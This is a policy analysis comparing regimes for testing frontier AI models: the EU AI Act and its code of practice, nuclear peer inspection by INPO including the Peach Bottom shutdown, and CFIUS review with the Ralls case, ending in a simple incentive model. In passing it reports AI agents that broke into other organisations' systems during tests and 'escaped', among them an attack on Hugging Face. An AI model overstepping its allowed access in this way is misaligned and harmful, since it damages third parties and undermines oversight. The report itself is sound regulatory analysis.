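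The main difficulty is deciding whose claims to block. If a safe harbour kept test results out of private lawsuits, the hospital could lose its best evidence against a company that had ignored a warning. Limiting the protection to state penalties would avoid this, but a large developer would gain very little from being spared SB 53's $1 million penalty, so the protection would probably also have to cover penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which California is now seeking from OpenAI.

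## The European Union's voluntary code with legal powers behind it

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, take a dangerous model off the market, a power SB 53 does not give California. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

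### The law and the code

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and is strictest about those with "systemic risk". The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model counts as having systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

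The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. OpenAI therefore still has to consider harmful manipulation, which is close to the danger it dropped from its own framework in 2025.

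An open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. Models on the market before August 2025 get extra time to comply, but this matters little for frontier models because developers replace them quickly.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the code supplies it. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and companies that decline to sign miss out on legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). A signatory can point to a method the Commission has already accepted. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act itself requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code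 when setting a fine.

A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the code, and say that it should expect more questions. A company might still choose not to sign if it thinks the code requires more than the law does.

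To fine a signatory for breaking the code, the Commission would have to show that the company had also broken the Act. California, by contrast, can penalise a large developer just for breaking the developer's own framework. Still, a signatory to the EU code that released a model it had judged too risky would struggle to explain how it had met its legal duty to reduce the risk.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

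Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This matters because Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which no authority can recall.

### From criteria to a decision

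The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats risk assessment as a process that lasts as long as the model exists. Its central rule, Commitment 4, requires signatories to specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces the commitment online.

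The developer sets the criteria in advance. For each main type of risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. If its model could already help amateur hackers, for example, the developer would also have to define a tier for a more dangerous model. The developer must then explain why staying within its criteria would keep the risk acceptable.

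Next, the developer compares the evidence with the criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of what the model can do, for later improvements, and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer's limit is a 25% success rate against a simulated company network, and its model succeeds once in ten attempts. That 10% rate is well under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 45%. A developer that took the margin seriously would run more tests or strengthen its safeguards before release. But the code does not set the size of the margin, so a less careful developer could call a much smaller one appropriate.

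The developer may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must improve the safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. Meanwhile, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The rule applies to development and internal use as well as to sales.

The code is much firmer than the safety frameworks in which companies said only that they "may consider" a pause. But the company still writes the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and judges the evidence against them, so OpenAI could have followed every step and still released GPT-6 Astra.

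The code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already complied or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act itself requires developers to evaluate their models but leaves the detailed rule on outside evaluators to the code, so Meta could argue that its own staff had done enough testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, may therefore have oversimplified when she described outside testing as an obligation under the Act.

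The AI Office also receives the developer's safety framework and a report on each model. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. Officials can check it, but they have no right to approve the release beforehand.

### What the Commission can demand

According to its website, the Commission can use Article 91 to request a developer's documents and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

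If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, after consulting a board of representatives from EU countries. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, up to everything the developer's employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer turn off its logs so that the developer cannot watch what the testers do. UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers to grant comparable access. The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, which is a useful check because the profession is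 small.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with certain duties, strengthen its safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the request for safeguards expressly depends on an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", even though a recall is a harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before a recall, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate.

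If the developer offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can also settle the case by making the offer legally binding. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's promises to the US government over Fable 5 were not legally binding.

A developer that refuses any of these requests risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and the higher figure applies. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion:

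3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

That is about 11 days of turnover. For the same company, the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million would equal roughly ten minutes of turnover. The percentage applies instead of the flat €15 million once turnover passes €500 million.

A fine on this scale would be hard to treat as an ordinary business expense, but the actual fine could be much lower, since the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

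### The first requests

The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, so his date is probably right.

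Mondaq describes two sets of requests for information from the Commission. One concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among them. Although the documents were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91 obliges a developer of a general-purpose model to answer.

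OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer questioning about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They then handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

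ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that part of the problem was that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

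In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. This was probably an informal inquiry rather than a formal case, because in November Virkkunen spoke of investigations as something the Commission could still open. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted a model or fined anyone.

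A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents had escaped during tests. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the incidents therefore fall outside the Act. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The lawyers' reading fits the wording of the exemption well when the model is unreleased, but less well when the company already sells it. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test in which an agent attacked real companies falls under that exclusion, even though nobody had planned the test that way. If the lawyers are right, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk before release may have no duty under the Act to stop work on the model, though a signatory would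 still have promised to stop under the code.

### Release without permission

A developer can put a model on the market without waiting for the Commission's approval, so none of this amounts to licensing. The developer must, however, notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold for systemic risk.

Suppose the developer whose model succeeded once in ten attempts releases it on 1 March and submits its report the same day. The AI Office reads the report, doubts that ten runs are enough and asks for more. If the developer's answer is poor, the Office consults the board, arranges access and runs its own tests. Throughout this process, the model remains available to customers and to anyone who wants to misuse it. If the model had needed a licence, the same doubts would have kept it off the market until the developer resolved them.

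Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that might lead to a fine. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it has made an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. The US government used export controls for a similar purpose in June, but the Commission would be applying a law written for AI, with published grounds for acting.

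An interim order could therefore stop a launch much as a refused licence would, except that officials would have to learn of the danger in time and gather enough evidence to act.

Reversing a release also has limits. The Commission can remove a closed model from the European market but cannot order a company to stop selling it in the United States or Asia. A hacker there could still use it against a hospital in Spain. To avoid a recall, a developer could launch elsewhere first and bring the model to Europe later, but this would not make the model safer. For an open-weight model, an interim order before release might be the only measure that works.

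### Delay, expertise and pressure from Washington

Critics asked for vigorous enforcement before the powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group that helped organise a public letter on the subject, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the attack on Hugging Face.

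The Commission's record under an older law, the Digital Services Act, gives reason to worry about delay. The Commission has supervised large online platforms under the act since April 2023. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it has opened more than a dozen cases, some of which have run for years, and made 20 preliminary findings of violations. It has fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million).

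The Commission replies that its decisions must stand up in court and that its aim is to improve services, not to hand out fines. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, agreed to make changes. This approach is reasonable for a platform that will still exist in five years. It suits frontier models less well because a two-year case would probably outlast the model, though it could still set a precedent for the next one.

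The second round of questions about Hugging Face came almost four months after the attack. That is a long time to take to find out how many incidents had occurred, although a fine within the same period would have been fast. The Commission had held its powers for only three of those months.

The AI Office's expertise is a more practical constraint. Before enforcement began, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a news service. The Office has since added 38 people to monitor AI companies, and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

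The Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, the Commission's right to demand a model's weights may be less useful than it seems, because officials need somewhere safe to run the model. They could test it on the developer's computers, but that would make them more dependent on the company they were checking.

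More staff would not solve every problem with self-assessment. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing its chatbot Grok, which users had used to make sexual images of real people, including children. A developer could similarly leave a danger out of its report under the code. The AI Office would then have to notice the omission, which is harder than checking the risks the developer did report.

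The US government has opposed European technology rules for some time. In 2025 it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a competition law. President Trump then warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission announced the fine despite the risk of retaliation, which is evidence that it will not always give way. The Commission may also find it easier to act against OpenAI than against Google, because several American states are investigating AI companies too, as Virkkunen pointed out, and California has sued OpenAI over the same attack.

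A demand for access to an unreleased American model would be a harder test. Britain had no legal power to insist when the White House intervened over UK AISI's access in September. The Commission may have such a power, depending on what the exemption for testing covers. If the Commission used that power against the wishes of the White House, a developer would have to choose between a European fine and a dispute with its own government.

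## Two older regimes: nuclear plant inspection and foreign-investment review

The European Commission has held its enforcement powers only since August, so there is little record of how AI companies behave when it uses them. Two American arrangements from the 1970s have longer records. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body funded by plant owners, inspects nuclear power stations but cannot close them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Buyers can usually choose whether to report a purchase, but the president can later undo an unreported one.

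### Inspections by other plant operators

INPO began in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, already existed and kept all its powers. The plant owners set up a second inspector because they recognised that one company's conduct affected all of them, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, even the well-run ones.

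INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It conducts a major inspection of each station about every two years. The largest teams have 18 to 25 experts, and INPO borrows hundreds of people a year from other companies' plants for such visits. The inspectors watch routine work and see how operators handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with INPO's own standards, which are often stricter than federal rules.

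INPO then scores the station from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, and gives the results to the company's chief executive in person. When inspectors find a serious enough gap, they record it and its causes as an "area for improvement", INPO's Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO then works with the station to make sure it takes the right steps.

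All this costs about $110 million a year, 11 times CAISI's budget, and members' dues cover most of it. INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months. The loaned employees know how plants currently work, and they bring what they learn back to their companies. They may also be reluctant to write a harsh report on a company whose staff could inspect their plant the following year.

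### Private ratings and the insurer

INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders, and INPO expects them to avoid using its documents in lawsuits. Plant staff can therefore admit a mistake to an inspector with less fear that it will appear in a newspaper or in court. But if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and has not reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

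The ratings matter partly because other chief executives discuss them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. There, an executive with a badly run plant has to face others whose businesses that plant endangers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

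If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership.

According to INPO, companies insured by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns collectively, have told INPO to send NEIL their evaluation reports. NEIL checks these for problems that could affect whether it can insure the plant. Accounts of INPO often describe a more direct link, in which a good rating lowers a plant's insurance premium. Losing insurance could be much worse than paying a higher premium, because federal rules require owners to insure their plants against accident damage. Collective ownership also gives each company a financial reason to care about the others' ratings, since a large claim by one uses up money they all own.

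### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that supervision and accountability were weak. A year later they returned ahead of schedule, found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the station a 5. Managers were so defensive about the result that Pate wrote a special letter to Everett. In April 1986 Pate met Everett and Austin privately after an error with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. The score improved to 4 that autumn.

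In June 1986 the NRC also raised concerns, reporting sloppy work and a sense of complacency, and in November its chairman met Everett privately. The company responded to both bodies with improvement programmes and a reorganisation, but operators' behaviour did not improve enough.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. They had told managers first, without result. INPO had found poor supervision and bad attitudes, but Pate's account does not suggest that its inspectors had discovered the sleeping. Staff can stay awake for a visit they know about, so the engineers who worked beside them every night were better placed to notice.

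Philadelphia Electric removed the plant manager, shift superintendents and control-room operators from their jobs and wrote a recovery plan. On 28 August Pate told the board committee that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the approach at head office had not changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. The company's managers kept telling the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, but the NRC did not accept this either.

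INPO gave the station another 5 in September. When its team presented further criticisms in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager then read allegations that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

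In a letter dated 11 January 1988, Pate called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at head office. He supplied copies for every director and asked the company to give others to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. INPO's private criticism so reached the regulator, the insurer and the companies that shared the losses.

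Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management. He and Everett both left in the months that followed, and Joseph Paquette was chief executive by September (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1988). That summer the NRC decided to fine the company and some of its employees, and it defended the decision in a letter to a state commissioner (NRC, 1988).

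The commissioner, Joseph Rhodes, was uneasy about how well the people involved knew each other. In an August letter from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, he noted that the NRC's chairman, two of the company's new nuclear managers and its newest director were all former admirals in the nuclear navy. In a small profession, a colleague's disapproval hurts more, but outsiders also find it harder to trust what regulators and companies agree in private.

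### INPO with and without the regulator

INPO criticised Peach Bottom for 27 months before the shutdown without getting the changes it wanted. Pate's 1988 letter largely repeated these criticisms, but the company's circumstances had changed. Its reactors had earned nothing for nine months, and the NRC had put Peach Bottom on its list of troubled plants, among those that needed the agency's approval to restart. Directors who ignored INPO therefore risked a longer shutdown. Once the NRC had the letter, its officials could also ask what the board had done about it.

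This is hard to reconcile with the view in Claims Journal that INPO works because of executives' involvement and private peer review rather than federal authority. Everett had already been through private meetings, low scores and the disapproval of his peers. These may well be enough for an executive who accepts that there is a problem, but Everett and his managers did not accept it until the NRC had closed the plant. Rees thought highly of INPO, but he too attributed its success partly to the NRC's power in the background.

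Still, INPO insisted that head office was responsible when the company was blaming its operators, and it took that message to the directors, who could replace the managers. The shutdown order alone might not have had the same effect. The NRC also doubted the company's story, so INPO cannot take all the credit. But Pate feared that the NRC might approve a plan that left the same people in charge, and he tried to prevent that.

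It is also difficult to tell how much each body contributed to the wider record. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have fallen markedly and that far fewer stations now receive low scores. But the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, owners had a commercial reason to keep them running, and no comparable group of American reactors was overseen by INPO but not the NRC.

INPO also has critics who think it has grown too cautious. Devanney argues in his blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* that the big utilities control it and that it has no competitor to restrain its costs or paperwork. He says a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. His complaint about control matters for AI even to readers who want more caution, because an inspector run by the largest companies could shut out smaller ones, as a costly licence could.

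### An INPO for AI companies

Six companies signed the White House accord, few enough that their chief executives could easily meet to discuss each other's audit results. The companies also share a reputation to some extent. The attack on Hugging Face led to questions for Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and a much worse incident could bring restrictions on companies that had nothing to do with it.

But AI companies compete far more directly than the utilities did when they founded INPO. An electricity company in Ohio in 1979 could help one in Pennsylvania without losing customers to it. If Google lent an engineer to inspect OpenAI, the engineer would see unreleased models and training methods worth a great deal to Google. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, but the engineer would still remember what they saw. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent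 inspectors, which would cost more and lose some of the benefit of being inspected by peers who do the same work.

Competition also makes AI developers' reputations less dependent on one another. A customer who stops trusting one developer can switch to another within a day, so one developer's failure may bring its competitors business. That would change only if an accident made people distrust AI models in general.

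INPO's methods suit some AI risks better than others. Its inspectors are good at judging whether people follow procedures, report problems and respond to alarms. In September 2026 OpenAI's staff apparently let a training run continue for hours after an alert, although the company's rule allowed only 30 minutes. An INPO inspector would recognise that problem. To test for it, an inspection team could stage a false alert at night and time the response, much as INPO tests operators with simulated emergencies.

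Deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release is a different task. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, and reactors do not gain new abilities between inspections. AI testers have to measure abilities nobody has seen before, with tests that may be out of date within months. An AI inspectorate could usefully score a company's working habits well before anyone could agree on a score for a model.

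Insurance would be slower to develop because an insurer of frontier models has few large losses from which to calculate a premium, whereas NEIL knows what a damaged reactor costs and which failures cause damage. The companies could still set up a collective insurer, which would give each a financial stake in the others' safety, but they would have to trust it with their worst audit reports.

An existing regulator is the hardest part of the nuclear regime to copy. The NRC could close Peach Bottom and keep it closed until it was satisfied with the repairs. No US agency has an equivalent power over AI models that was designed for safety. The European Commission comes closer, but only within Europe, whereas Philadelphia Electric could not move its reactors out of the NRC's reach.

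### Why foreign buyers report their own deals

CFIUS faces a different problem from INPO's, because it needs information from companies that may have nothing in common except wanting to buy an American business. The Treasury chairs the committee, which dates from 1975 and whose members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Justice. It considers only whether a deal would harm national security.

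For decades companies could decide whether to report a deal. According to the Treasury Department (2022), the benefit of reporting was a potential "safe harbor" letter. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the president will normally review it again. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists the main exceptions, such as a material misstatement to the committee or a serious breach of conditions the companies had accepted.

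A company that does not report a deal has no such protection. CFIUS can open a review after the sale is complete, and the president can order the buyer to sell. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that this power never expires.

Suppose a foreign company buys an American maker of sensors, and a forced sale would later cost it $60 million. Reporting the deal would cost $1 million in fees, lawyers and delay. If the buyer thinks there is a 5% chance of a forced sale, its expected loss from staying silent is:

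5% × $60 million = $3 million

Reporting the deal is then cheaper. If the buyer puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is only $600,000, and the buyer would probably not report the deal. Officials therefore hear about many of the sensitive deals and few of the harmless ones, without having to list everything that is sensitive.

Filing is attractive partly because it usually succeeds. Between 2022 and 2024, according to CFIUS's *Filing Guidance*, the committee cleared 95% of the deals that companies submitted in a full notice, including 13% that it cleared with conditions. The companies abandoned the other 5%. A condition might keep foreign owners away from certain data. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year to check compliance.

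The review also has deadlines. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a short declaration. It has 45 days to review a full notice, and up to 45 more if it opens an investigation. If it refers the case to the president, the president has another 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

Reviews can run past these limits. In 2025 companies withdrew 58 notices during an investigation, often to allow more time to negotiate conditions, and later refiled 51 of them, which restarted the clock. Government shutdowns suspended the deadlines for more than 120 days in total. A 30-day review of an AI model could be extended in the same ways, and the developer would find it hard to refuse a suggestion to withdraw and resubmit.

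### The Ralls wind farms

In March 2012 a company called Ralls bought four businesses that held land and permits for wind farms in Oregon. Its two owners were Chinese nationals connected with Sany, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer, according to Paul Hastings. The site was near a US Navy installation. Ralls completed the purchase before CFIUS began its review, so it had no safe harbour when officials objected.

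On 28 September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the wind farms. Ropes & Gray (2014) puts the company's losses at about $6 million. Ralls sued. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether a court could review such a decision at all, and Ralls lost at that level.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the result in July 2014. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) held that judges could not overrule the president's conclusion about national security but could decide whether he had reached it by a fair procedure. The court found the procedure unfair because the government had taken Ralls's property without due process of law. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the opinion, dissented twelve years later when the same court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

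The court required the government to tell the company what it intended to do, show it the unclassified evidence, and give it a chance to rebut that evidence, according to JD Supra's *Shedding Light on CFIUS*. The government could withhold classified evidence. Ralls had already met officials and submitted material, but the court found this insufficient because the company had not known which concerns to address. Anthropic was in a similar position when the Fable 5 letter took effect, because it had received only verbal evidence and had no formal chance to reply.

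The ruling did not return the wind farms to Ralls. In November 2014 the district court ordered CFIUS to disclose the unclassified material, let Ralls respond in writing, and then send the president an updated recommendation, as *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports. The president could still have reached the same decision, but a company that sees the evidence can correct a factual mistake or offer a fix that officials have not considered.

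The ruling may protect a company that skips the review better than one that cooperates. Ralls had a strong claim because it already owned the wind farms. JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* notes that most buyers file before they complete a purchase, when they do not yet own the property. The same could happen with AI developers. If officials order a developer to withdraw a model that customers already use, it can point to lost contracts and sales. A developer that submits its model before launch and is asked to wait may find it harder to show that the government has taken anything. A testing law could remove this difference by giving developers the same right to see the evidence and reply, whether or not they have launched.

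### Why Congress made some filings mandatory

The voluntary system has a weakness when a buyer expects CFIUS to block its deal. The buyer can't get a safe harbour, so it may stay silent and hope that nobody notices. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had reported. It investigated 90 of them, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. The numbers are probably this small both because most unreported deals are harmless and because CFIUS has time to look closely at only a few.

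Congress changed the system in 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. Lawmakers were worried mainly about Chinese investors gaining access to American technology, sometimes through stakes too small for CFIUS to review under the old law. The president can make a buyer sell its shares in a chip designer, but by then the buyer may already have learned the designs. Officials therefore needed to know about these deals beforehand.

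The new law required a declaration for certain deals, including some in which a foreign government has an interest in the buyer. The Treasury Department expected a declaration to be no longer than about five pages. The main rules took effect in February 2020, and that May the Treasury proposed changing which investments in critical technology companies required a filing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS*.

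Most filing remained voluntary. Of the 140 declarations that CFIUS reviewed in 2025, 51 were mandatory. The committee found two violations of the filing requirement that year. Congress had kept the safe harbour for ordinary deals and required filing where parties were most tempted to stay silent and a late order would help least.

### A safe harbour for AI models

A similar bargain could give AI developers a better reason to submit their models for testing. Officials would have, say, 30 days to examine a model. If they cleared it, they would promise not to order it off the market later because of facts they already had. A developer that released its model without a review would get no such promise.

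This might appeal even to a developer that distrusted the government, because the developer would gain protection from a later order. It would not depend on a shared reputation or good relations between companies, and it would not need an exact limit on risk. CFIUS judges each deal on its facts and publishes no score that a buyer must achieve, yet companies keep filing because they know who will decide, roughly how long it will take and what they will gain from clearance. AI developers have had little of this certainty under the secret White House framework.

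The small number of developers would help too. CFIUS has to search for unreported deals among thousands, whereas OpenAI releases its new models publicly. Officials would have more trouble detecting a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research, so a purely voluntary scheme would work less well for such models.

A CFIUS clearance can last indefinitely because it covers one buyer and one business, and the important facts are mostly known when the committee decides. An AI model's risk can change after its release. Suppose officials clear a model and someone later publishes an easy way to bypass its safeguards. If the developer made no false statement during the review, officials might be unable to act under an exact copy of the CFIUS rule.

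The promise would therefore have to be narrower. It could cover only the version officials tested and lapse when important new evidence appeared. The developer might still receive written reasons and a fixed time to repair the safeguards before any order took effect, except in an emergency. That is much less than a permanent clearance, and some developers might decide it was not worth a month's delay. Its value to them would depend on how likely they thought an order was without it.

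Like the CFIUS system, a voluntary AI testing system would work best where a late order could still repair most of the damage. Ralls could sell its wind farms at a loss, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, so Congress's reasoning in 2018 suggests requiring developers to give notice before releasing them, even if testing remained voluntary for other models.

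## What the cases share, and what keeps companies cooperating

Foreign buyers report their deals to CFIUS because they risk a later order if they don't. AI developers face that kind of risk under only some of the arrangements for testing their models.

| Arrangement | Who makes the finding | Who acts on it | Strongest consequence | Has anyone used it? | Does refusing the test avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
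| Testing by UK AISI and CAISI | The institute | The developer | A damaging published result | Yes, UK AISI | Mostly |
| June 2026 executive order | NSA and other agencies | The developer, at officials' request | A limited release | Yes, in effect, for GPT-5.6 | In law, yes |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | A shutdown | Yes, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |
| Company stop rules | The developer | The developer | A halt to training or release | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, because the developer picks the tests |
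| Audits and state safety laws | An auditor or a state attorney general | The developer's board or a court | Penalties, up to $3 million per violation in New York | No known case | Only where the audit is voluntary |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, then the AI Office | European Commission | A recall, and fines of up to 3% of turnover | No | No |
| INPO and the nuclear regulator | INPO or the NRC | The plant's owner or the NRC | Closure of the plant | Yes, Peach Bottom in 1987 | No |
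| CFIUS | CFIUS | The president | A forced sale | Yes, Ralls in 2012 | No |

In four of the eight cases, a company can't avoid the consequence by refusing the test. Officials have used their power in three of those four, and none of the three problems came to their attention through a voluntary test. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5, contractors reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and CFIUS reviewed the wind farms after Ralls had bought them. Officials have to learn of a danger before they can use a backstop power, but they can learn of it from someone other than the company.

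In the AI cases, how harsh the consequences were has had little to do with how strong the published evidence was. Officials intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale despite more worrying published results. A developer therefore can't rely on a good score alone to avoid trouble. Of the powers over AI models in the table, the European Commission's are the most carefully written, but it has not used the strong ones, so most of the evidence comes from improvised measures.

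### When a company gains by submitting a model

Suppose a company must decide whether to submit a model for voluntary testing. Taking part brings a benefit, A, such as free expert advice or good relations with officials. With probability p, the testers reach a bad finding and the company loses S through delays, repairs and lost sales. If the company stays out, officials catch the problem anyway with probability q, and the company loses N.

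On average, taking part is worth A − p × S, and staying out costs q × N. The company therefore submits the model if:

A + q × N ≥ p × S

In an invented example, taking part is worth $50 million to a company but carries a 20% chance of a bad finding, which would cost it $1 billion. A company outside the scheme has a 10% chance of being caught, which would also cost it $1 billion.

50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 150

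0.2 × 1,000 = 200

The company stays out, because 150 is less than 200. If officials raise the chance of catching outsiders to 20%, the left side rises to 250 and the company joins. It would join at any chance of 15% or more.

Suppose officials try to look tough by raising the cost of a bad finding from 1,000 to 1,500, but only for companies in the scheme. The right side becomes 300, which is more than 250, so the company leaves and the harsher penalty applies to no one.

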